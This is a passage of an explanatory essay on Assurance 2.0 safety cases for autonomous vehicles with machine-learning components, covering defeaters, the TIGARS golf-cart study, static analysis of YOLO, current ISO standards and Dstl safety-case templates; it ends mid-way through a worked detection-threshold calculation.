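# Assurance 2.0 Safety Cases for Autonomous Vehicles and Machine-Learning Components

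## What Assurance 2.0 asks of a safety case, and why machine learning makes it hard

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a nuclear protection system, for example, the developers write the case, and a regulator or an independent assessor reads it before agreeing that the system may operate. Engineers have written structured safety cases since the 1970s. Test reports and design reviews show only that people did a lot of work, so the case also needs an argument for why that work is a reason to believe the system is safe.

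Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed it in a short manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, after seeing that existing cases worked poorly for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. Robin Bloomfield, of the London safety consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, had assessed software for nuclear reactor protection. John Rushby, of SRI International, a research institute in California, had built tools for proving mathematically that software meets its specification. They write of "assurance cases", which include safety cases, because the same form also serves for security and other critical properties.

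Assurance 2.0 responds to newer technology by making the safety case stricter, and its developers expect this to reduce paperwork. An author who may draw any diagram has too many choices, and a reviewer then has to work out what each arrow means.

### Claims, argument steps and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something that people observed or worked out, such as the results of a test campaign. An argument step connects evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one, and comes with a written justification. Drawn as a diagram, the safety case looks like a tree, with a single top claim ("the car is safe to operate in this town") and evidence at the tips of the branches.

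Older notations let a step take any form. Bloomfield and Rushby allow five, which they call blocks. In a case for a self-driving car they might look like this:

| Block | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a precise meaning | "The car is safe around pedestrians" becomes "at up to 30 km/h, the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its lane" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | "The car brakes in time on the road" becomes "the car brakes in time in the simulator" |
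| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | "The car copes with every hazard on the list" becomes one claim for each hazard |
| Calculation | Computes or proves a value in the claim | "The car stops within 10 metres from 30 km/h" follows from a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s² |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim directly to evidence | "The car completed 200 test stops on wet asphalt" rests on the test track's report |

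The list came from an analysis of the steps in actual safety cases, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021).

Evidence usually enters a safety case in two steps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". A measured claim might be that an object detector found 9,900 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a set of test images. The useful claim is that it will find pedestrians on the roads where the car drives. The measured claim covers only the test images, so someone has to justify inferring the useful claim from it.

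They illustrate how that move goes wrong with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that came back from missions, and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. Because the count included only aircraft that had survived, it showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the areas with fewer holes, rather than the fuselage, which had seemed the obvious choice.

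### Why the steps should be deductive

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) use an example from a tutorial by the safety researcher Holloway. A teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four subclaims: Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these four are enough. They may not be, because all four could be true of someone who has never driven at night.

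A step of this kind is inductive, meaning that the subclaims suggest the parent claim without guaranteeing it. In a deductive step, if the subclaims are true then the parent claim must be true as well. Assurance 2.0 gets from one to the other with a side-claim, an extra claim that justifies the step itself. For Tim it would be something like "these four matters are the only ones that bear on whether he drives safely". The logical form is then

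(side-claim ∧ subclaim 1 ∧ … ∧ subclaim n) ⇒ parent claim,

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". When the team splits a claim about a car over a list of hazards, the side-claim is that the list is complete and that the team has considered the hazards in combination as well as singly. It needs evidence of its own, typically that competent people carried out a recognised form of hazard analysis.

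Bloomfield and Rushby prefer deductive steps for two reasons. Every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, since otherwise it would be deductive, and they want that doubt written down. They also want a finished case to read as an informal proof, so that a reviewer who accepts the evidence and each step must also accept the top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach "natural language deductivism", which began as Trudy Govier's term of disapproval. Some philosophers think it a mistake to treat everyday argument as a kind of proof. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are concerned only with safety arguments, which can be more regimented than conversation. I think a more practical worry is that an argument is easy to make deductive on paper. Anyone can make a weak step valid by adding the side-claim "nothing else matters". This leaves the uncertainty as large as before, but somebody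 must now produce evidence for a previously unwritten claim. Bloomfield and Rushby more or less concede this in their manifesto. They allow a draft case to carry an unsupported placeholder side-claim, "something missing here", as a visible reminder. Where a deductive step proves impossible, they want the gap acknowledged and given special attention.

### Defeaters, indefeasibility and residual doubts

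A defeater is a stated reason for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, "the car failed to brake for a cyclist" rebuts "the car brakes for every cyclist". An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as "the track tests used a single dummy, always in the same orange jacket". The claim may still be true, and better evidence may restore its support, but if the claim is false, either the claim or the car has to change.

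In Assurance 2.0 the team writes defeaters into the case and attaches each one to the claim or step it threatens. The argument above it then no longer counts as established. The team may refute the defeater with a small argument showing that the doubt is mistaken. If the doubt is justified, the defeater is "sustained", and the team has to change the case or the system. A sustained defeater makes the threatened claim unsupported rather than false, because most defeaters do not show that the opposite is true. The team may also judge the doubt insignificant and accept it openly.

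People who build a safety case for their own system tend to notice what favours it, and recording objections helps counteract this bias. Reviewers may also find that the team has already answered their questions in the written record.

The standard for a finished case is indefeasibility, which *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines as meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. The idea comes from epistemology. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* illustrates the problem behind it with a woman who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so she holds a true belief for a bad reason.

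An indefeasible case may still contain residual doubts, which are defeaters that the team has not fully answered but has recorded and accepted as remaining risks. For example, a car's designers might rely on past failure records and provide for the loss of only one sensor at a time, while knowing that two could fail on the same drive. The team has to weigh both the chance that it has misjudged the doubt and the worst consequences if it has. Bloomfield and Rushby grade these doubts by the resulting risk. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, and the team must remove or reduce it. A minor doubt does not, but many together might, and they suggest that ten could be tolerable and a hundred not. If the total risk from minor doubts stays below the threshold, they call those doubts manageable. Negligible doubts are so trivial that even a large number of them would not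 matter.

Taken literally, the standard would require a team to know that it has overlooked no doubts, which no team can know. In practice, the standard has to rest on how hard people looked for them. Counting defeaters is a poor measure of that, because a team can inflate the count with trivial variations. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to judge the search as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's track record and the diligence of the people using it. That seems right, but it presupposes a track record, and they acknowledge in their 2024 account that recording defeaters systematically is new and that the best ways of finding and managing them still need evaluation.

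### A pedestrian detector and its daytime images

In an invented example, a team has a camera and a neural network, the detector, that marks the people in each image. The test images contain 10,000 pedestrians, and the detector finds 9,900 of them. From this result, the team claims that "the detector finds pedestrians", with a side-claim that the test images are representative of the scenes in which the car will drive.

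A reviewer notices that all the images were taken in the daytime and records this as a defeater. It is an undercutting defeater, since nobody has shown that the detector fails in the dark. The test results would have been the same whether or not it does. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend formal measures of evidential weight that compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. By such a measure, these images have no weight as evidence about night driving. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, gives this kind of mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as a typical reason for recording one.

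The defeater is justified, so the claim is now unsupported. The team first tries to repair the case by collecting new evidence, driving the camera around after dark and labelling the pedestrians in the images. The detector finds 4,930 out of 5,000 pedestrians on lit streets and 820 out of 1,000 on unlit lanes outside the town.

The results of the night drives resolve the doubt for lit streets. For unlit lanes they count against the claim, because they show that the detector misses nearly one person in five there. The undercutting defeater has become a rebutting one. This is still progress of a kind, since nobody knew about the problem before the night drives.

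The second repair is to narrow the claim, because more photographs of dark lanes will not help unless the detector improves. The claim becomes "by day, and at night on lit streets, the detector finds at least 98 in 100 pedestrians". Both sets of results support this if the images are a fair sample of those conditions.

A narrower claim supports less, and the claims higher in the tree depend on the original one. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe keeping the weakened claim and adding a second beside it, so that the two together imply the original. Here the second claim would be "the car drives only by day or on lit streets". This restriction belongs to the car's operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather, speed and traffic in which it is designed to work. The restriction has to be enforced, which may require a map of street lighting, a light sensor, and a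 plan for a power cut that darkens the road mid-journey. Each of these will face defeaters too, but they are mostly questions about conventional engineering, which engineers have more practice answering.

A claim can also be narrowed too far. "The detector found 98 in 100 of the pedestrians in these images" is about as secure as a claim can be, but it is useless because it only repeats the measured claim. A narrowed claim must still cover the roads where the car will drive.

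### What can be indefeasible about a component that fails

The detector in the example misses people, and it will probably miss another within minutes. It may seem odd to hold it to a standard under which no credible new information would change the judgement.

The standard applies to the claim, though, and the claim can allow for some errors by the detector. A single miss refutes the claim that the detector finds every pedestrian, but some misses are expected under the claim that it misses no more than 2 in 100 in specified conditions. Claims in Assurance 2.0 may state failure probabilities, and one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000. Such a claim would be overturned by, for example, a higher miss rate in fresh images from the same conditions, or the discovery that some test images had also been part of the training set.

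The claim therefore has to be worded precisely. The manifesto gives the example of an analyst who claims that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the analyst has to sharpen the claim to N successive failure-free demands and no other failures. The detector's claim has a similar weakness because it doesn't define a miss. A camera that records 30 images a second will photograph the same person many times, so the same miss rate can represent different levels of danger. A hundred misses could mean that the detector lost a hundred different people for an instant each, or that it lost one person for more than three seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h covers about 28 metres.

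The manifesto also separates two kinds of uncertainty in a claim like this. Statistical uncertainty comes from running a finite number of tests, and more testing reduces it. The other kind concerns whether the test was sound, such as whether the labels were right or the images came from the right places. Ten times as many daytime photographs would have made the team's figure much more precise without addressing the reviewer's objection.

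A secure claim can also be unfavorable to the system. For example, a thoroughly justified finding that a detector misses 2 pedestrians in 100 might be a strong reason not to rely on it alone.

### Why learned components are hard

With conventional software, one person specifies what a program should do ("close the valve when the pressure exceeds 10 bar"), another writes the code, and a third can check the code against the specification. Assurance 2.0 relies on this. A typical case proceeds by substitution from high-level requirements to detailed ones and then to the code, and much of the argument depends on claims such as "this source code satisfies this specification".

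A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. The pedestrian detector is one, and it has no written specification because nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like as a pattern of pixel values. Instead, engineers collect images, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels well enough. Because the data serve as the specification, a gap in the data is a gap in the requirements, and it is easy to overlook. If no training image shows a person in a wheelchair, a reviewer has no written specification that would reveal the omission.

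The network is also opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute the difficulty to components that engineers develop by experiment, from limited examples, without being able to say how the result works. With ordinary code, an engineer can often argue from a tested input to an untested one because she can see that the same lines handle both. She can't see this in a neural network, and changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can alter the output. A correct answer on one photograph is therefore only weak evidence about another that looks nearly identical, which makes it harder to support any side-claim that the tested images represent the rest.

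Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. The daytime images are a simple example. A move to another town can also cause a shift, as can snow, a replacement camera, or a new kind of scooter. Developers often make their test set by holding back part of the collection they used for training. This hides the problem because both parts show the same streets and reflect the habits of the same photographers. As in Wald's example, a sample can seem large enough until someone asks how it was selected. A shift can also occur after the case is complete, so the team may have to reconsider a doubt it had correctly refuted.

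These problems are most serious for side-claims about completeness. A team can support a claim that it has identified all the hazards by citing established methods and people with long experience of using them. To claim that a detector's tests are complete, however, the team would have to show that they covered every condition that affects the network, and these may not be the conditions that affect a human driver. Engineers will think of darkness, rain and fog, but the network may be sensitive to something nobody would think to list, and it is much less clear what evidence could rule that out.

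In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for near-complete understanding of how a system works, but they leave the new challenges of machine learning to other papers. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that engineers should treat a learned component in a self-driving car as an untrusted black box and check it from outside with guards, which are runtime checks, usually simpler than the component they monitor. They think attempts to make the component itself trustworthy provide little credible assurance. They also admit that a guard for perception may itself need machine learning, since it is difficult to perceive a road without it. The safety case must therefore make some claim about a learned component, even when engineers trust it as little as possible. If a car depends on a camera to see people, its safety case needs a figure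 for how often the camera and its detector fail, and a statement of the conditions in which that figure holds.

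## An autonomous road vehicle: the TIGARS study

TIGARS (Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS) was a British and Japanese research project on the safety of self-driving road vehicles. Adelard led it, working with Nagoya University, Kanagawa University, the Japanese company Witz, and City, University of London. According to Adelard's *TIGARS* page, the funding came from the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure and from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which Lloyd's Register Foundation runs with the University of York.

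The team's main test vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land. It had a stereo camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It recognised people and vehicles using YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used open-source neural network for detecting objects. The control system set the cart's speed based on the output of the sensors and YOLO. The cart was a research vehicle, and its builders had not followed any automotive standard. The team also experimented on Donkey cars, which are radio-controlled models steered by a neural network.

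*Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) reported early results. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) followed with eight technical notes in two collections. The team used the outline of a safety case mainly to find problems. They worked down from the claims they wanted to make about a self-driving vehicle and up from the evidence that existing techniques could supply, and recorded the gaps between the two.

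### From the vehicle down to the detector

The top claim in the team's template is that there is high confidence that the system "meets key properties", which the team calls vague. Making it precise requires deciding whether "the system" means a vehicle or a whole transport service, and which properties matter. A slow vehicle on closed land needs different functions and levels of performance from a self-driving car on a motorway.

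This step is hard because developers often don't know the answer yet. Bloomfield and colleagues write that companies in the industry typically try out technologies on an experimental platform and work towards a product in stages. Until a company says what the product is for, nobody can work out how trustworthy the detector needs to be. A detector that is good enough for a golf cart might later be used in a city's transport system, where a fault in it could stop hundreds of vehicles at once.

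Below the top claim, the template divides the vehicle into its parts, then divides each part's claim by properties such as timing and reliability. It uses this order because safety is a property of the whole vehicle, while a single part, such as a camera, is judged on properties such as whether its output is late or wrong. For each part, the team wants to show that its correct behaviour has been defined, that it behaves that way when the vehicle enters service, and that it will continue to do so. They then split the claim about a learned sensor into one about the platform, meaning the software and hardware that run the network, and one about the trained algorithm. Another branch lets the case rely partly on a guard, so that it can require less of the network.

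The template also claims that somebody will notice when a change is needed, that the changes people agree to make will be adequate, and that they will carry them out properly. One of the project's experiments shows why retraining a neural network makes these claims difficult to support. The team trained a network to classify communication sessions on a computer network as clean or as attacks, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. Bloomfield and colleagues call these errors "regression faults".

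They point out that this is less than 0.5% of the test set. But at 99% accuracy, the retrained network made about 1,700 mistakes, so nearly half of its mistakes were new. The data were network traffic, so the figure can't be applied to pedestrian detectors. The same thing can happen in other networks, though, because retraining changes a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and can alter its answers on inputs it used to handle well. A team that retrains its detector therefore cannot keep its old test results in the safety case just because the average has improved.

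### Where the standards of 2020 ran out

Car makers usually justify their software by showing that they followed a standard. The main one, ISO 26262, deals with harm from malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails. A second document, ISO/PAS 21448, dealt with harm that occurs without a malfunction, when a sensor or an AI component reaches its performance limits or a driver misuses the system. In early 2020 it covered driving automation only up to level 2, where a human driver must still supervise.

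The safety argument for a learned component could not rest on compliance with a standard, because no validated standard for machine learning in vehicles existed. Bloomfield and colleagues did not think that evidence from road trials was likely to be enough by itself either.

Bloomfield and colleagues also found that no automotive standard covered safety at the level of the service rather than the individual vehicle. Suppose a driverless car develops a fault and pulls over onto the hard shoulder. By the standards of vehicle safety this is a good outcome, but the passengers are now sitting beside fast traffic with no driver to help them. Somebody has to know where they are, send another car and warn others.

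The team invented a driverless parcel service to see what such a standard would have to deal with. They wrote a short specification for it, checked this against IEC 62853, a general standard for systems that keep changing during use, and added more than 20 specifications as a result. Some requirements still had only partial support or none. The team could say only that others might be met if the vehicle's makers had followed ISO 26262 or ISO/PAS 21448. The vehicle standards were therefore still useful for supporting lower-level claims in the service's case.

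The team applied PAS 11281, a British code of practice that Adelard had written on how security affects vehicle safety, to the golf cart. They found that the cart's development had dealt with security only in a preliminary way. They also carried out a hazard and operability study, in which analysts consider what would happen if each flow of data in a design were missing or wrong. The team included deliberate attacks among the possible causes.

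One entry in the resulting log for the camera's data flow is "no image". The cause might be a hardware failure or somebody tampering with the lens. Either could make the cart stop unnecessarily, which would be dangerous in the middle of a junction. The log lists a cross-check against the LiDAR as a mitigation, and the team recommended adding diagnostics for a dead camera feed and for poor image quality. Entries like this are useful for identifying defeaters, since each describes a specific way a claim about the sensor could fail.

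### Reasoning and evidence more than structure

In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues were unsure whether machine learning would need argument blocks of its own in addition to the existing five. A year later, they were more confident that the five blocks could deal with structure, and they saw the significant new challenges as "associated with reasoning and evidence rather than structure".

The branch about guards, for example, claims that the guard and the sensor together satisfy a requirement. The team comments that its structure is unremarkable, and an engineer could draw much the same diagram for a conventional protection system. The difficulty is in supporting the claims at the bottom of the diagram. The engineer has to argue that results from trials or simulation apply to real roads, show how reliable a learned sensor is, and show that nobody has tampered with its training data.

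They responded with an approach called "Assurance2", an early form of Assurance 2.0. It already separated inductive from deductive steps, made defeaters explicit, and included measures of how strongly evidence supports a claim. They also recommended writing counter-cases, which argue that the system does not have the property claimed. By the time of the notes, they had trained 50 engineers in these ideas and had 200 more on a waiting list, but they describe the ideas as at various stages of maturity.

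The diagnosis is convincing about evidence, but it is less clear that structure is a solved problem. The team left many side-claims out of the template to keep it short, and said that a real case would have to state and justify them. A decomposition is easy to draw if nobody has to show that it is complete, and its completeness is as much a question of the argument's structure as of the evidence.

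### What a proof about a neural network would support

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property. The team reviewed the published techniques and asked which claims in a vehicle's safety case each one could support, but they did not attempt a proof about YOLO.

Most of the research concerned pointwise robustness, a network's resistance to the imperceptible changes in an image that can alter its output. Let f be the network, x an image, d a measure of the distance between two images, and η (the Greek letter eta) a small limit. The network is robust at x if

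f(y) = f(x) for every image y with d(x, y) ≤ η.

That is, no change smaller than η alters the answer. Proving this was hard even for small networks. The earliest method the team describes, by Pulina and Tacchella, handled a network with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. A later method by Huang and colleagues handled networks with six layers and hundreds of neurons, but it assumed that only some of the neurons mattered for a given input, an assumption an attacker could exploit.

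The team's main objections would apply even if the proofs were easy. A proof covers the neighbourhood of one image, and nobody can list in advance all the images that a car will meet. Distance between images is also a poor guide to what people see in them. For example, the distance between two greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels can be defined as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. Brightening every pixel by 5 levels out of 255 then gives a distance of 500, and hardly anyone would notice. Changing a patch of 5 by 5 pixels by 100 levels also gives 500 but might erase a distant pedestrian, so no value of η allows the harmless change and excludes the serious one.

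An attacker also does not need imperceptible changes, since covering up a stop sign is simpler. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that they "fail to see the claim" in a vehicle's safety case that pointwise robustness would support.

The proof supports the claim that the network's answer on a particular photograph will not change if the photograph is altered by less than η. This resembles what Bloomfield and Rushby's later work calls a measured claim. Faster proof tools would not provide the missing step from this to a useful claim about roads.

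The team was more hopeful about a tool called Reluplex, which can check a network against written requirements. Its developers had tried it on a version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had already built that system as a large lookup table, so the requirements existed before the network did. Engineers might be able to specify some of a car's route-planning components as fully, but they can't do this for a camera's detector. The team suggested that vision systems may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety.

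### What code analysis found in YOLO

A neural network runs inside ordinary software, which can have ordinary faults. The team examined YOLO's C and C++ code by static analysis, which means inspecting a program without running it. They used a commercial tool, Polyspace Bug Finder, and also checked the code against the MISRA guidelines, a set of rules for writing C in critical systems. The analysis covered the program that classifies images, the code for training the network, and third-party code for graphics processors and webcams. Among the problems it found were these:

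| Finding | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Many places where the program releases memory without checking that this is valid | The network loads weights that are wrong but look plausible |
| Files left open and memory never released | Crashes, corrupted data or unpredictable behaviour |
| Possible divisions by zero in the training code | A crash, if the system is trained while in use |
| Two processes that may use the same webcam image at once | Missed objects, wrong labels, or objects that aren't there |

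The webcam fault was in demonstration code, which the team assumed for the exercise that someone might reuse in a car. These were all potential faults, and the team did not trace any of them to an actual error by the golf cart. Tracing them would be hard because a wrong number in a neural network passes through a long series of multiplications and may or may not change the output. In a conventional program, an engineer can usually see what a list of numbers is for, and so what would happen if one were wrong. The team planned next to go through the code by hand to find which functions the faults affected.

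Evidence of this kind belongs to the platform half of the argument. It can support a claim such as "the program computes what the trained weights specify, without crashing or corrupting its data", but not the claim that the network recognises pedestrians. In the team's laboratory trials, YOLO often misclassified a printed picture of a car as a bed, and cleaner code would probably not have prevented these errors.

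Still, the test results for a detector depend on the code. Suppose a detector finds 98 in 100 pedestrians in a careful trial, but a memory fault then causes the car to load damaged weights. The car is now running a different network from the one tested. In Assurance 2.0, this would be an undercutting defeater for the substitution step from the tested detector to the installed one, and static analysis is a sensible way to answer it. Code and learning are also harder to separate during training, because a mathematical bug in the training code can affect the weights. The team left that problem for further work.

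They were more worried about Python, which developers use for much machine-learning software. A Python variable can change type while the program runs, which makes the code hard to analyse in advance. In 2019 they wrote that no static analysis tools existed for Python, and in 2020 that only simple checkers existed. They advised companies to consider rewriting safety-critical Python code in a language that tools could verify.

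That has since changed somewhat. In *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023), the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed YOLOv7, a later version of the detector that is built on the Python framework PyTorch. The reviewers, who included the TIGARS co-author Heidy Khlaaf, used two static analysis tools that work on Python, Semgrep and CodeQL, and also read the code. They found twelve security issues, five of high severity, and advised against using YOLOv7 in mission-critical applications. Semgrep found one of the twelve, and CodeQL found only code quality problems. Such tools look for suspicious patterns, so a clean result does not prove that the code is free of errors.

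One of the twelve findings is directly relevant to safety cases. Before deployment, YOLOv7 can be converted to another format by "tracing". PyTorch runs the network on a sample input and records the operations it performs, so the recording misses any different path the network would take for another input. Trail of Bits produced an input for which the original and traced networks gave different outputs. A team could therefore test the original network thoroughly and then install a traced version that behaves differently, even with no hardware fault and no change to the weights. The full report, Trail of Bits' *YOLO Security Assessment* (2023), also lists the lack of an adequate testing framework. Such a framework might have caught some of these problems earlier.

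### How far the case came

TIGARS outlined a case for a generic autonomous vehicle and worked out some branches in more detail. It did not complete a case for the golf cart, and the team never claimed to have shown that the cart was safe. They left two substantial parts of the argument outside the project: trust in the supply chain, and the claim that the deployed vehicle is the same as the one they evaluated. They also said that the claims at the bottom of the template needed further research, especially those about learned components.

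The case omits what matters most for the detector, which is a figure for how often YOLO may miss a person and the conditions in which that figure would hold. The team judged that techniques for verifying neural networks were not yet mature enough to support claims about how a learned component behaves. The work on YOLO's code provides evidence about an actual component, but it supports only the claims about the platform, and the faults it revealed were still unresolved when the project reported.

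### What the standards cover now

Some of the gaps in the standards have since narrowed, although ISO 26262 still deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 became a full international standard in 2022. UL 4600, which gives guidance on safety cases for autonomous products and on reassessing them throughout a product's life, was a draft out for ballot when the TIGARS notes appeared and was published later in 2020.

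Two newer ISO documents come closer to providing what the project found missing. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It covers what ISO treats as the three sources of unsafe behaviour in an AI component: random hardware errors, systematic errors, and "output insufficiencies", which would include a detector missing a pedestrian even though nothing has broken. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) gives guidance on showing that an automated driving system is safe, including after the vehicle enters service. It applies to levels 3 and 4, where the system drives in some conditions without constant human supervision. ISO has already marked both documents for revision.

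Developers therefore now have an agreed account of the properties of an AI component that a safety case might make claims about. They have less help with evidence, which the TIGARS team considered the harder problem. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning, but ISO says it does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A team with a pedestrian detector must still decide for itself what evidence would show that the detector is good enough.

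The standards also continue to leave a gap above the vehicle level. ISO/PAS 8800 covers vehicle-level behaviour, though it includes outside AI that can affect the vehicle's safety, and ISO/TS 5083 covers a driving system installed in a vehicle. Dealing with passengers stranded on the hard shoulder is still mainly up to whoever runs the service.

The standards also omit prototypes. ISO/PAS 8800 is for vehicles in series production, so it would not cover the golf cart. ISO/TS 5083 does not cover safety during development, and it exempts systems that were already in development or operation when it was published. But the TIGARS team argued that development is when a company decides what its vehicle is for and how far it will have to trust the detector.

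## A defence transport vehicle: from "acceptably safe" to requirements that can be tested

Around the time TIGARS reported, Adelard was also writing a set of safety-case templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK's Ministry of Defence. According to Adelard's *Dstl* page, the aim was to create reusable fragments of argument that help assure autonomous systems, including those that depend on machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) contains the resulting templates, which cover requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, guards that monitor such a sensor, and changes after deployment.

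Bloomfield and colleagues wanted their templates to provide general structures, with enough discussion for a team to adapt them to its own system. Using the templates would take more thought than filling in a standard form for a will.

They considered a surveillance drone and a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, but not marsh or minefields. They assumed both would have only passive defences, such as armour plating, so that safety would seldom conflict with the mission. They left out the ethics and law of autonomous weapons. They call these uses "rather modest" and say the choice reflects how hard it is to justify the safety of systems with machine learning. Even so, the vehicle would share the ground with military personnel, ordinary traffic, animals, and possibly members of the public and people trying to attack it.

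Adelard held two workshops in the summer of 2020 to gather defeaters. The June workshop covered requirements for autonomous systems, and the July one covered a sensor and its guards. Participants included people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl, and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Bloomfield and Rushby outlined the July workshop in a presentation in February 2021. After a briefing, the participants wrote down their doubts in silence, worked on them together online, then grouped them and decided what to do about each. Writing first is sensible because a group that begins by talking tends to follow whoever speaks first. Bloomfield and Rushby described this as work in progress because the team was still exploring how to record and present defeaters.

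### Replacing "safe" with a list of requirements

The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues take this to mean that it meets its safety requirements well enough for the duty holders, who are formally responsible for the risk, to sign off those requirements under UK defence policy. The team usually has to show that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that the team has taken every practicable measure to reduce it.

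The argument then takes two steps. A substitution replaces "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets its requirements". A decomposition splits the new claim by time, into one claim about the day the vehicle enters service and another about the rest of its life. If R is the set of requirements, the argument has the form

The vehicle is acceptably safe if the requirements R capture everything safety depends on, the vehicle meets R at deployment, and it continues to meet R afterwards.

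The side-claim for the substitution is that R captures everything, and much of the difficulty lies in supporting that claim. A vehicle could meet every requirement and still run over somebody asleep in the grass if nobody had thought to write a requirement about people lying down.

The template supports the side-claim with an argument that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. They are well-defined if each one meets accepted standards of quality, such as being unambiguous and testable. They are complete if they cover every relevant safety issue, from deployment to disposal, and valid if meeting them would make the risk tolerable and ALARP. A requirement can be well-defined but not valid. For example, "Stop for anyone on a marked crossing" is well-defined, but at a base where people cross wherever they like, it would not protect pedestrians who cross elsewhere.

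To show completeness, the team can draw up a matrix that maps each known hazard to the requirements that address it, and another that maps each law or standard to the evidence of compliance. But the standards had gaps, which TIGARS also found, so a team could comply with everything available in 2021 and still be unable to say that its list of requirements was complete.

### Where learned components fail the usual tests of a good requirement

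Bloomfield and colleagues list a dozen qualities of a good requirement. Some are no harder to achieve for a learned component than for any other software. For example, a team can still specify how quickly a detector must respond or how much memory it may use. Four others are harder to achieve.

A requirement should be traceable, so that an engineer can follow it to the part of the design that satisfies it and to the tests that check it. She can trace "apply the brakes if the radio link fails" to a few lines of code, but "detect people" only to an entire neural network or a large body of training data. A team can recover some traceability by grouping its test images by hazard, such as people half hidden behind a parked lorry. Such a group shows that somebody tested for the hazard, but not which part of the network deals with it or whether the images cover every way a lorry can hide a person.

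A requirement should also be verifiable. No test can show that a detector finds every person, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend setting a threshold for acceptable performance and justifying any shortfall. Choosing the threshold takes expertise in both risk and machine learning, because it depends on what a statistical measure of the detector's performance implies about the chance of an accident.

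Ambiguity is hard to avoid because nobody can describe all the inputs formally. A system-level requirement may be as brief as "always yield to traffic on the left". Below that level, most of the detail is in the training data, so the usual criteria for requirements apply to the data too. If some labellers draw a tight box around each car and others leave a wide margin, the requirements are inconsistent, even if the written documents contain no contradictions.

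Finally, a requirement should be feasible, but a team using unproven technology may not find out whether it is until late in the project. If the detector does worse than expected, Bloomfield and colleagues allow the team to adopt a more realistic requirement. This is reasonable if the team also changes how the vehicle is used, for example by keeping it away from places where people walk. Otherwise the team has made the requirement easier to meet by making it less valid.

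### From a bystander's risk to a detection threshold

One of the eight example requirements in the templates is that the system shall "limit the risk of injury or death for non-involved persons". Non-involved persons are members of the public and staff who don't work with the vehicle. The acceptance criterion is that the risk is tolerable and ALARP, which can't be tested by running a detector on photographs. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the kinds of analysis that lead from such a requirement to a performance threshold, but they give no worked numerical example. The figures below are invented, except for the first.

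The team starts with a risk matrix, a table that sets out how likely an accident of each severity may be. In the templates, a "remote" failure might have a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 over a year. Suppose that the duty holders accept this as the limit for seriously injuring a bystander because the vehicle failed to see them. The hazard analysis then has to establish how often somebody is in the vehicle's path and what else might prevent a collision. The team estimates that:

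- a bystander is in the vehicle's path 1,000 times a year;
- if the vehicle doesn't react, the person fails to get out of the way 1 time in 10;
- a separate obstacle sensor fails to stop the vehicle 1 time in 1,000.

Let T be the tolerable likelihood per year, n the number of encounters, a the chance that the person doesn't move, and b the chance that the obstacle sensor fails. The detector's probability of missing a person, p, must then satisfy

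p ≤ T / (n × a × b) = 0.00001 / (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.001) = 0.0001.

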